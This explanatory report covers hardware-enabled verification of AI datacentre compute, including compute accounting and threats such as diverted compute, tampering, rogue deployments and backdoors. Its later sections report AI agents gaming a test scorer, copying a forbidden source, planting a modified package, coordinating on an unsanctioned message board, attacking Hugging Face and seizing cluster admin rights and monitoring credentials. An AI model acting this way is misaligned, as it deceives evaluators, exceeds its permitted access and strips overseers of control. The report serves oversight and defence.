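# Hardware-enabled verification of AI compute use: proof for third parties and defence against subverted compute

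## How AI datacentres run work, and who wants it verified

Hardware-enabled verification uses chips, sensors or network equipment to produce evidence of what work an AI datacentre ran, so that nobody has to rely only on the operator's word. That work is mostly training AI models and running them for users. Regulators, customers and rival states might want this evidence to check that a company or country has kept a rule. A company that develops AI might want it to find out whether a person or a piece of software has been using the company's chips without permission.

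*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for months. It concludes that states could eventually check each other's compliance, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against attack. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) points to processors already on sale that can prove to a distant party that they are genuine and have current security updates, and proposes extending this "patchwork" to cover a whole datacentre.

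### The path of a job

NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud companies that buy its hardware, shows roughly what a large site looks like in 2026. The basic unit is a tray with two ordinary processors (CPUs) and four GPUs, the accelerator chips that do nearly all of the arithmetic. A rack holds 18 trays, or 72 GPUs. Sixteen racks make a block of 1,152 GPUs, and a site can have up to 64 blocks, or about 74,000 GPUs. Another block holds the machines that control the site, the main storage, and the firewalls facing the outside world.

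When a developer rents such a site, it shares control with the operator. Under NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the operator is responsible for everything from the building's physical security up to each server's operating system and the software that assigns work, while the tenant is responsible for its own programs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that some leading AI firms manage their own datacentres, in which case the operator and tenant are two departments of the same company.

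A researcher who wants to train a model on a thousand GPUs for two weeks first sends the request to a scheduler. According to NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide*, Slurm, a free scheduler, is widely used for training, though customers are moving to newer platforms. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, describes a central program that keeps the queue and reserves servers for each job, and a small program on every server that waits for work, runs it and reports back. Slurm can also record each job in a database. Under NVIDIA's division of duties, the operator controls the scheduler, but a developer that rents bare servers can run its own.

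The chosen servers then load the job. Their CPUs run the operator's operating system and, on top of it, the tenant's program, which fetches data from storage and passes work to the GPUs. Beneath the operating system is firmware, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in place when the power goes off. Some firmware starts before the operating system, which has to rely on it without verifying it, so anyone who can change the firmware can in principle undermine everything above it. Operators therefore deny tenants access to firmware. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* lists what a tenant may reach, and the list excludes the startup firmware and the small management computer on each server's board, which staff use to restart or reconfigure the machine remotely.

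Next, the tenant's program sends the GPUs instructions and numbers, and they compute and return results. The tenant chooses the program, and the GPU maker writes the firmware inside the chip.

A large model needs many GPUs at once, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Within a rack they do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and between racks over a cluster interconnect. A third network joins the servers to storage and the outside world, and a fourth carries the operator's management commands. Engineers call traffic among the servers "east-west" and traffic to storage and the outside world "north-south", and most proposals for monitoring traffic use these terms. The operator configures these networks and confines each tenant to its own share of them.

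Storage holds the training data, the model and its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the half-trained model. Long jobs depend on checkpoints because hardware fails often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites a run on about 16,000 GPUs that was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. After each failure, engineers or their software restart the run from the last checkpoint. The records of a single training run can therefore show many stops, restarts and replaced servers, so a gap in them is not evidence of wrongdoing.

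At each of these steps, the operator's staff can touch the machines, and a tenant normally cannot. Someone standing at the rack can swap a part or attach a device, and remote software checks may miss it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices will soon give full assurance against a highly capable adversary, and assumes there will be cameras, sensors or even guards for as long as a verification system is in place.

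### What the chips do in training and in inference

A language model consists of weights, often many billions of numbers. In a forward pass, chips take text split into fragments called tokens and multiply it by the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the next pass. Inference, which means running a finished model, consists almost entirely of repeating these steps, and it doesn't change the weights.

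Training starts with the same forward pass, on text whose continuation is already known. The software measures how wrong the prediction was. A backward pass then computes, for every weight, which way a small change would reduce the error. The chips pool these results across the cluster, adjust the weights and go on to the next batch of text. A forward pass is usually approximated as two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and a backward pass as four. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, while inference takes about 2 × N per token.

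Training and inference also use a datacentre differently. A big training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks and writes checkpoints. Inference runs on many smaller groups of chips, each serving its own copy of the model, and its volume rises and falls with demand. Its output leaves the datacentre in small pieces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that the packaging around each token of a streamed chatbot reply takes up about 200 bytes. Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work. A model generates many answers, which is inference, and training software then adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were.

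The best public data on the mix of jobs in an AI developer's clusters are a few years old. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 at Shanghai AI Laboratory, on two clusters with a total of 4,704 GPUs. On one cluster, pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of general text) made up 3.2% of jobs but used 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test models, made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of GPU time. The median job on each cluster lasted two minutes. These figures exclude serving models to users, which the laboratory did on a separate cluster, so a company with a large public chatbot would have a different mix.

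### Provers, verifiers and the tools between them

The prover is the party that runs the compute and has to show what it did with it. The verifier checks the prover's claims. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as something that either developers or third parties can do, so the verifier need not be an outsider. The paper lists the verification of compute workloads as an unsolved problem.

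When the prover and verifier are strangers, each distrusts the other. In Cankaya's hardest case, where they are hostile states, the verifier fears that the prover is secretly breaking the agreement, and the prover fears that the verifier wants to steal its weights, code and training data. Handing over complete records would let the verifier check compliance, but it would also expose those secrets. Most proposals avoid this problem by using two standard cryptographic tools.

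A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, a kind of fingerprint. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, it should be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output, or to find an input that produces an output chosen in advance. A company can therefore make what is called a commitment, by giving a verifier the hash of today's records while keeping the records themselves. If the verifier asks for the records next year, it can recompute the hash and compare it with the original to detect any change made since the handover.

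The other tool is the signing key. Keys come in pairs. NIST's *Digital signature* explains that the private key signs data and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact data, but it does not keep the data secret.

Neither hashing nor signing makes a record true. A company can hash a false log and so commit itself to it, and an intruder who can use a signing key can sign anything. Whether a record can be trusted depends on where it originates and who can reach the key, which is why so many proposals rely on hardware.

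### A regulator's question and a security team's question

A regulator may want to check whether a company carried out a large training run that it never reported. According to the news site PPC Land, the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of the provider expecting it to. The provider must also explain how it reached its estimate. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce such duties with fines.

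The estimate comes from the provider, which the regulator has reason to distrust. Heim and colleagues observe that public authorities often depend on companies' own reports for their view of frontier AI, and that these reports may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing. When a developer rents hardware from an independent cloud company, that company's billing records and basic usage data can help. A developer that owns its datacentre has no such independent record. The problem is worse between states, because the owner may be a government acting together with all of its companies. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to limit their own AI programmes if they cannot trust that others are doing the same.

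An honest developer may also want to verify its own compute use. Its security team might want to know whether the company approved every job that ran on its cluster last month. The team would be worried that an intruder, an employee with too much access, or an AI agent working on the company's own systems might take chip time, alter a job or run a model outside its permissions.

AI agents are the newest suspects on that list. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report whether their internal models can execute commands, with what privileges, and whether the models can extend their own access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility of models with unsupervised access to GPU clusters. Both works list what developers should disclose, but neither establishes how many companies grant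 such access.

The regulator in the first case is looking for a few enormous jobs, while the security team also has to account for the many small ones. The two Shanghai clusters ran about 684,000 GPU jobs in six months, or some 3,700 a day, and the study found that around 40% of jobs failed. Nobody reviews that many jobs by hand, and an unapproved job of modest size would be hard to pick out among so many similar ones.

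Both verifiers might start with the cluster's logs. The Shanghai researchers drew on the scheduler's database, the programs' own output, and readings of GPU activity and power taken every 15 seconds. Comparing these sources would catch someone who hid a job from the database but left the power readings alone, since the job still draws electricity. But all of these records pass through software, and whoever administers the software can change them. Slurm comes with one tool for modifying the state of the cluster and another for managing the accounting database, and running a large system requires both. The regulator's suspect is entitled to use such tools, while an intruder or a rogue employee may have gained access to them. The scheduler's records also omit any work that didn't go through the scheduler.

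The security team has some advantages over the regulator. It can read its own company's code, enter the building, and copy logs as they arrive to a separate machine that someone who later breaks into the cluster cannot reach. These copies are cheap and worth having, but they do not help if the intruder already controls the server that writes the log, because a false entry is then false before it is copied. Extra copies held by the owner add almost nothing for the regulator. Both the security team and the regulator need a record that an administrator of the cluster could not have forged, which is the basis of the argument for building one system to serve both.

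## Claims about compute use and compute accounting

The contents of such a record depend on what the prover wants to claim. A verifier can check "we own these 10,000 chips" by walking through the building with a list of serial numbers. "Nothing ran on them last month except the jobs we told you about" is a much stronger claim, and a verifier can't confirm it by examining any single job, however closely.

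Most of what regulators and security teams want to know lies somewhere between the two. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, sort claims about workloads, the jobs that run on AI chips, into three groups: how much computation there was, what kind of work it was, and details of the model or data. If claims about the chips themselves go before these, and the claim that nothing else ran goes after, the order from easiest to hardest is roughly this:

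1. Which chips exist, and who owns them. In one building this is a matter of counting, but across a country somebody may own chips that the verifier has never heard of.
2. Where the chips are. A chip that can prove its identity can also answer a timed signal from a known place, which limits how far away it can be.
3. What software they loaded. A chip can sign a statement about the firmware it started with (an attestation), though this leaves open which jobs ran afterwards.
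4. How much they computed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter inside the chip that counts clock cycles or something similar, and a key that signs the count.
5. What kind of work they did, which could be training, inference, or something unrelated to AI such as a climate simulation. The clues include how many chips worked together and how they exchanged data.
6. Which model and data the work involved. A regulator may want to know that a training set contained no material on building weapons, or that the developer really ran a required safety test. Answering puts the developer's secrets at risk.
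7. That nothing else ran.

The order isn't strict. Counting chips becomes one of the hardest tasks on the list when the owner is a state that wants to hide some of them. Checking some rules also takes only part of the list. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier checking a cap on how much computing power a country owns needs to know about the chips but not what they do.

### Positive and negative claims

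A positive claim is a claim that a certain job ran as described. Suppose a customer pays for answers from a large model and suspects that the provider is using a smaller, cheaper one. To show which model it used, the provider needs evidence only about that customer's jobs, whatever the rest of the datacentre was doing.

A negative claim is a claim that something did not happen, for instance that a company did no training beyond the runs it declared. Records of the declared runs can't establish this, because perfect evidence for ten training runs would look the same if there had been an eleventh. To rule out an eleventh, the verifier needs a record of everything the known chips did and an inventory of all the chips. Otherwise, the run could have taken place during a gap in the record or on chips missing from the inventory.

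Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four checks: that declared work happened as declared, that it complied with the rules, that known clusters did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. A cheating prover will target the weakest check, so an excellent record of known clusters is of little use if nobody is looking for hidden ones. A prover could also combine a small violation in a known cluster with another in a hidden one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check well below the overall limit, for example at half of it.

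Narrower negative claims can be easier to verify. If a rule concerns only training, the verifier doesn't have to know what each inference job did, as long as it can establish how much of the compute went to inference. Another option is the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, which would record all traffic between a datacentre and the outside world. They note that it doesn't directly prevent covert workloads, only the export of their results. That might be enough for a company that mainly fears theft, but it wouldn't verify a ban on training.

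*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) states the negative problem for a single GPU, which is to check that it runs nothing beyond the work the operator declares. Hidden work uses electricity, so a power meter that the operator can't tamper with would include it in the reading. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the meter registers only the combined draw, while the operator controls how the operations divide between declared and covert work. The meter also can't confirm that the declared work ran at all. To support the negative claim, even with a trustworthy total, a verifier therefore has to establish the positive claims that each declared job ran and used a certain amount of compute, before subtracting it from the total.

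### Training transcripts

The idea of ruling out a forbidden training run by accounting for the permitted ones goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The paper proposes that firmware on each chip interrupt the work at random moments and copy the part of the model the chip is holding. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip either stores a hash of it or sends the hash to a server the verifier trusts.

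For every training run, the developer also keeps a "training transcript". It contains the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the model saw them, and the checkpoints saved during training. When an inspector finds a hash of weights on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. A large forbidden run would leave hashes on many chips, so the developer would have to reveal the run, refuse to cooperate, or forge a transcript. Shavit proposes testing transcripts by re-running parts of them, but leaves open how to catch a good forgery reliably.

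Verification here relies heavily on random inspections, and Shavit estimates how many a verifier would need. If an owner has 100,000 chips of the NVIDIA H100 class, and each saves a snapshot about once every ten days, the verifier would have to inspect around 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. For a run about a quarter of that size, the number rises to about 3,000. Shavit also estimates that policing runs of 10²⁵ operations across a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. That would require some 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Ten million chips is probably too low by now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million datacentre GPUs in 2023 alone.

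These figures all assume that the inspector picks chips from a complete list, and they leave out exempt chips. Shavit thinks some exemptions would be unavoidable at first, because AI chips are also used for other scientific work and there is no straightforward way to tell training jobs from the rest. An owner could then prove only that no forbidden run took place on the chips it let the verifier monitor.

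### Compute accounting and workload receipts

The aim of compute accounting is to explain all of the chip time. As Baker and colleagues define it, a verifier first establishes how much AI compute a prover used in total, then checks that declared jobs account for a high fraction of it. If the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, no such run took place on those chips.

The same approach could in principle work for electricity, data or staff. Baker and colleagues choose compute because high-end AI chips have relatively few other uses and take up a lot of space, whereas electricity has many uses and a stolen algorithm fits on a small drive. The term "compute accounting" does not have a settled meaning. O'Gara and colleagues use it for signed measurements of how much a training run computed. These provide some of the figures needed to compare total compute with the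 declared jobs, but do not include the comparison itself.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the entries in a compute account could be produced. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that can monitor what goes in and out. For each piece of work, it would issue a signed receipt showing which data the chip processed and how. If three devices contribute X, Y and Z operations to an intermediate result, the processors can combine their receipts into one showing that the result took X + Y + Z operations, and then produce another showing only that the total was below some limit L. The developer could show a regulator the last receipt and keep the others private.

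Adding up operations across chips is difficult because chips pass results back and forth, so the same operations can be counted twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, gives an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a count of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. The report proposes keeping a separate count for every chip and, whenever a newer count for the same chip arrives, keeping the higher figure. Such a log for a million chips would need about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that the chips already exchange.

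The count can also miss operations from an earlier run if a half-trained model from that run is loaded as if it were ordinary training data. The companion report suggests that an auditor could inspect outside data and vouch for its hash, or that the hardware could impose a delay before anyone uses the data. It estimates that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait for new data, a chain of runs would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

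Receipts alone support only positive claims, because a developer can withhold the receipt for anything it wants to hide. To support negative claims, Petrie and colleagues require the receipts to add up to the datacentre's total capacity, with the extra processors confirming which chips were idle or offline. In a similar scheme from Baker and colleagues, chips issue "workload certificates" that include the GPU-hours each job took. If the verifier knows how many chips there are and how long they were running, withholding a certificate leaves some hours unaccounted for. In 2025 a limited version of these certificates existed, but the comprehensive version had only been outlined.

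Neither scheme can track results after they leave the monitored chips. Someone could take a finished model elsewhere and train it further, or connect several models, each below the limit, into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues think cautious limits would contain much of this, but they concede that the hardware can't determine who really benefits from a job.

### A month on 10,000 chips

An account can be kept in operations or in hours of chip time, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a datacentre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure Shavit uses for an H100. Newer chips are faster, but the argument stays the same. A 30-day month has 2.592 million seconds, so the most these chips could do in a month is:

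10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.592 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Real jobs fall well short of this maximum, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. The share they achieve is called their utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the datacentre performs about 10²⁵ operations in the month, roughly the threshold for the EU's notification duty.

If somebody diverts 500 of the chips for the whole month, those chips perform about 5 × 10²³ operations at the same utilisation. For comparison, Shavit estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations and that training Chinchilla took just under 6 × 10²³.

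| | Nothing diverted | 500 chips diverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips on declared work | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Operations on declared work | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 9.85 × 10²⁴ |
| Apparent utilisation of all 10,000 chips | 40% | 38% |
| Chip-hours on declared work | 7.2 million | 6.84 million |
| Chip-hours unassigned | 0 | 360,000 |

If the verifier knows only that utilisation lies between 35% and 45%, it should expect a total between 9.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared work falls well within this range and matches the output of 10,000 chips at 38%. The range is about five times as wide as the amount that went missing. In the worst case, where the chips really run at 45% and the verifier would accept 35%, about 2,200 of them could do other work before the total fell below the accepted range.

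A ten-point range is not especially pessimistic. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers have set it up, although large training runs commonly reach about 50%. Which operations to count is also somewhat ambiguous. Training programs often recompute an intermediate result because that is quicker than fetching it from memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires.

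Counting in chip-hours avoids these problems. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The declared jobs used 6.84 million of them, which leaves 360,000, or 5%, that belong to no declared job. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of utilisation. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour too, and Baker and colleagues think that electricity meters on the servers, with some protection against tampering, could count chip-hours.

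But this accounting depends on knowing which chips worked on which job. A dishonest operator could enter all 10,000 chips under the declared job, leaving no hours over. The verifier would then have to check whether the job needed 7.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe one method, which divides the job's operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at a deliberately high estimate of utilisation. If the estimate is 45%, the declared work justifies 6.08 million chip-hours and leaves 1.12 million unexplained, so the verifier would be right to be suspicious. But if nobody had diverted anything and the chips had run at 40%, an honest operator would be suspected over 800,000 unexplained chip-hours, more than twice the amount actually diverted in the first case.

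Baker and colleagues recognise the risk of false alarms. They suggest using a realistic estimate of the best achievable utilisation, and perhaps helping operators to reach it. They also suggest checking whether each chip's power use and data traffic fit the job it was supposedly doing, which is closer to what a compute account requires. The account's basic unit should be one hour of an identified chip. Each hour should be assigned to one identified job using evidence from the chip or sensors around it, not just the operator's schedule. Counting operations is still useful for checking whether a job could plausibly have needed the hours assigned to it.

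The precision needed depends on the verifier. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for several months, so 500 chips running for one month would fall below the scale they are trying to police. But a developer that finds 500 of its own chips doing unknown work would want to know why.

### Errors that remain

An account in chip-hours must include the hours when chips are idle because they are waiting for a job, under repair or kept as spares. If the operator can label any hour idle without proof, it can hide undeclared work in those hours. Idle hours therefore need evidence just as jobs do, such as a low power reading or a signed statement from a processor that monitors the chip.

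Failed jobs are harder to account for, because they use chip time and may leave no output. If each of the 419 interruptions in the 54-day run mentioned earlier had wasted just ten minutes, the run would have lost 70 hours, or about 5% of its time, which is the same share as the 500 diverted chips in the example. A system that issues receipts only for results would miss this time. The flexHEG method for counting operations may also leave out work on messages that a chip never sent, such as failed attempts to generate training data. An account meant to cover every hour has to include crashes, with enough evidence to show that each one really was a crash.

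An account of compute use can be accurate for every chip in the inventory and still miss a second site that uses unlisted chips. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips on the 14-nanometre process or better, which efficient AI training chips require. An international body could count the chips these plants make and follow each one through packaging and sale. It would record each chip's identity number and owner in a directory, which owners would have to update when they resell a chip or it breaks. Random inspections would then confirm that owners still had the chips listed under their names. If a large number of one owner's chips were supposedly lost or destroyed, that would justify an investigation.

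A directory of this kind would come too late for many chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the security features the scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. These untracked chips limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect. The minimum detectable size should rise with the number of old chips still in use and their speed relative to new ones. Several owners could also pool a few chips each. To counter this, Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling the world's entire stock, which takes far more inspections. A developer can check its own datacentres more easily, because it can compare its purchase records with what is in the racks.

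The last kind of error is a false label. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of its compute on inference and 20% on training, when its whole datacentre is training one model. The account assigns every chip-hour to a job, so its totals are correct, but it mislabels the jobs. The same is true if a developer reports one long training run as several short ones. Shavit would counter this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a verifier can reproduce, so that nobody could present a partly trained model as a new one.

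Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split or alter jobs to avoid regulation. They call this "compute structuring", by analogy with people who break up bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. Detection would use data that the companies mostly collect already, such as the hardware a customer books, how long it runs and how much traffic it sends. Seferis and Fist support their argument by reasoning through scenarios. They assume that fewer than ten companies could host the largest training runs, that these companies would check customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, and that customers would be unwilling to spend more than about 18 months training a model. The argument is much weaker for a developer that owns its datacentre.

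An intruder can also hide a job from a security team by running it under the name of an approved project. The compute account will then show no unassigned hours, so the team will find the job only by checking whether the work matches its label.

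## How compute can be subverted: diversion, tampering, rogue deployments and backdoors

An intruder who runs a job under an approved project's name is subverting the developer's compute, that is, using or altering it against the developer's will. Employees and AI systems can do the same. For verification, four kinds of subversion matter most:

- Diverted compute is chip time that goes to work the owner did not authorise.
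- Workload tampering is a change to the code, data, settings or results of a job that the owner did authorise.
- A rogue deployment is a model running on the developer's own machines outside the permissions and monitoring that should apply to it.
- A backdoor is a hidden function that someone can use later. A model backdoor gets into a model during training and responds to a chosen trigger. A hardware backdoor sits in a chip or its firmware and gives someone secret access or control.

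A single incident can involve several of these kinds of subversion, but it is useful to separate them because they leave different evidence. Diversion uses chip-hours that a complete account should reveal, while tampering and backdoors may not add any chip-hours to the total.

### Telling the threats apart

An engineer who trains a hobby model on 50 idle chips over a weekend without the company's authorisation is diverting compute, even if no other job slows down and the company loses little apart from electricity. If the company let staff use spare capacity, the same job would be legitimate, but readings from the chips would be identical. A security team therefore needs a record of what the company allowed as well as what ran. If the engineer instead ran one of the company's unreleased models without its usual restrictions, that would be both diverted compute and a rogue deployment.

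Suppose an approved training run uses the right code and chips for the right number of hours, but somebody has replaced part of the training data. This is workload tampering, and checking the chip-hours wouldn't reveal it. If the new data teaches the model to respond to a secret trigger, the tampering also creates a model backdoor. An honest mistake in preparing the data could produce the same readings and mismatched files, so evidence about compute can't show whether the change was deliberate.

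An approved agent that starts a second copy of itself is a harder case, because starting copies may be part of its job. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to launch a small number of subagents and divide work among them, using a tool it provides. A copy launched this way is ordinary, but it becomes a rogue deployment if it runs without the monitoring that covered the original or with access the original was never given. Such a copy would usually divert compute as well, but if it runs on chips already reserved for the first agent, all chip-hours are still accounted for.

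An unauthorised copy started by an agent is a rogue deployment even if the agent doesn't hide it. METR (2026), an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, rates incidents for concealment separately in its June progress report. One scale measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, including by acquiring or using resources it was not supposed to have, and a second measures what it did to conceal this. An agent that openly starts an unauthorised copy would score only on the first scale.

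The last case is a backdoor that was already in the code when the company approved it, perhaps in a free software library that thousands of other companies use. Nobody tampered with the workload after approval, so only approved code ran, and a hash of the code would match the hash on file. Evidence about compute can show that a job matches what somebody approved, but it can't make up for a review that missed some of what the code could do.

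### Diverted compute

Anyone who can submit a job or reach a server may be able to divert compute, including employees, outsiders with a stolen password, and AI agents with access to a cluster. They get computing power without paying for it, and can use it or sell it. The diverted work always leaves some physical trace, because it draws electricity, keeps chips busy and often produces network traffic. If compute was diverted, the claim that nothing else ran is false, and so is the narrower claim that certain chips were idle if the work ran on them.

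Outsiders have been stealing access to AI services for at least two years. In May 2024, Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) recounts that Sysdig then put the worst-case cost to a victim at $46,000 a day, a modelled figure rather than an observed loss. By 2025, intermediaries were reselling access to stolen AI services on a black market.

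Attackers have since also begun to target companies that run models on their own servers. Many of these companies use Ollama, which does not ask for a password by default. Clark cites a count of about 175,000 Ollama servers, in more than 130 countries, that anyone on the internet could reach. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig watched someone use one such server for about eight and a half hours to power an automated hacking tool that was still under development. The same tool returned two days later for about another six and a half hours. It attacked only private practice targets, and Clark accepts that it might have had a legitimate purpose, but the theft of compute was illegal either way.

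The tool requested at least seven models from the server by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server does not supply. Clark infers that the operator had redirected the tool from a paid service to a free one.

According to Clark, the owner of such a server would see elevated compute and an open port. Even the elevated compute might be hard to notice in a large datacentre. Suppose the tool made 1,000 requests of 3,000 tokens each to a model with 8 billion weights, about the size of some of the models it asked for. At two operations per weight per token, that comes to:

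2 × 8 billion × 3 million ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

An H100-class chip running at 40% utilisation could do this in two minutes. A server that answers one request at a time is much less efficient, so the real chip would have been busy for longer, but the compute used is still tiny compared with 500 chips diverted for a month. On a busy public service, it would be indistinguishable from normal changes in demand.

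On a small server with few users, a record of chip activity would have shown many hours of inference that didn't match any user's work. It wouldn't have shown what the inference was for, because the chip does the same arithmetic whether the model is planning a break-in or summarising a meeting. Sysdig knew the purpose only because it could see the requests, each of which included the tool's full instructions. For thefts this small, the owner would do better to check that each request comes from an authorised user than to look for missing chip-hours.

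### Workload tampering

To tamper with a job, someone must be able to change its inputs or outputs. Engineers who can edit the code or training data can do this, as can whoever runs the storage system or the server from which jobs download their software. They might do it to sabotage the job, falsify a safety test, or cut costs. If a job has been tampered with, the positive claim that it ran as described is false.

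Subverting compute may leave no physical trace. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, warns that a company or a rogue employee could dramatically change a model's behaviour without users knowing by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message. These instructions may be only a few pages long, so editing them would hardly alter the chip's workload. Replacing a model with a smaller, cheaper one is easier to detect from outside the chip because the smaller model needs fewer operations per token. Logical traces are usually better evidence than physical ones. For example, a file may no longer match its approved hash, or repeating part of the work may give a different result.

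Ruiloba Portilla discusses model substitution mainly as something AI companies might do to their customers. In that case nobody has subverted the company's compute, because the company made the change itself. But if a developer rents a datacentre and the operator's staff replace the model, the developer is the victim. Both the customer in the first case and the developer in the second need a trustworthy record of which model produced the answers.

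OpenAI describes an attempt at tampering on 9 July 2026, during a test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. An agent put a modified software package, under the name of a trusted one, into the cache of an internal server from which other machines fetched their programs. The agent had been assigned a machine to break into, and it aimed to get that machine to run the package, which would give the agent control. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had loaded the package.

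The package never ran, so evidence from compute would have shown nothing wrong on 9 July. If a machine had started it, a signed record of the software's hash would have exposed the change, but a record of only the software's name would have looked correct. Chip-hours and power readings would have been little help in either case. The team could have caught the substitution earlier by checking the cache's contents against a list of approved hashes.

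OpenAI's investigation also found that, during an earlier training run, an agent told to recreate a software library without seeing the original had found a way to reach the original and copied it into its answer. The training software scored the answer as a success and adjusted the model's weights to make such behaviour more likely. This might count as tampering with results, or just as cheating on an assigned task. Either way, the chips carried out the training run as OpenAI had configured it. A verifier who repeated the recorded weight updates would get the same weights and could correctly conclude that the run was genuine, but that check would not reveal that the model had been learning to cheat. OpenAI identified the pattern afterwards, in a review that drew on the models' written reasoning.

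### Rogue deployments

An intruder at an AI company may find it easier to run a model on the company's own computers than to steal it, because a large model's weights are a very big file and sending them out might set off an alarm. An insider, or an AI agent with enough access, could also start an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off. In each case, the culprit gets a capable model without the usual restrictions.

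Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for this already exist in companies that run their most capable models internally for long periods. These models often have more compute than the public versions, and outsiders see less of them.

A rogue deployment on its own chips leaves traces, because the weights have to be in the chips' memory and every token takes electricity. If the developer claims to have listed all the models it is running, the rogue deployment makes that claim false. It is much harder to detect from the hardware that a listed model has exceeded its permissions. The best-documented incident so far, at OpenAI in July 2026, was mostly of this second kind.

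OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the security test mentioned above to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

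As far as METR could tell, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

METR did not examine what agents did to OpenAI's own systems, so the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a server in the company's research environment and then administrator rights over a cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took over connections inside the test environment that other agents were using.

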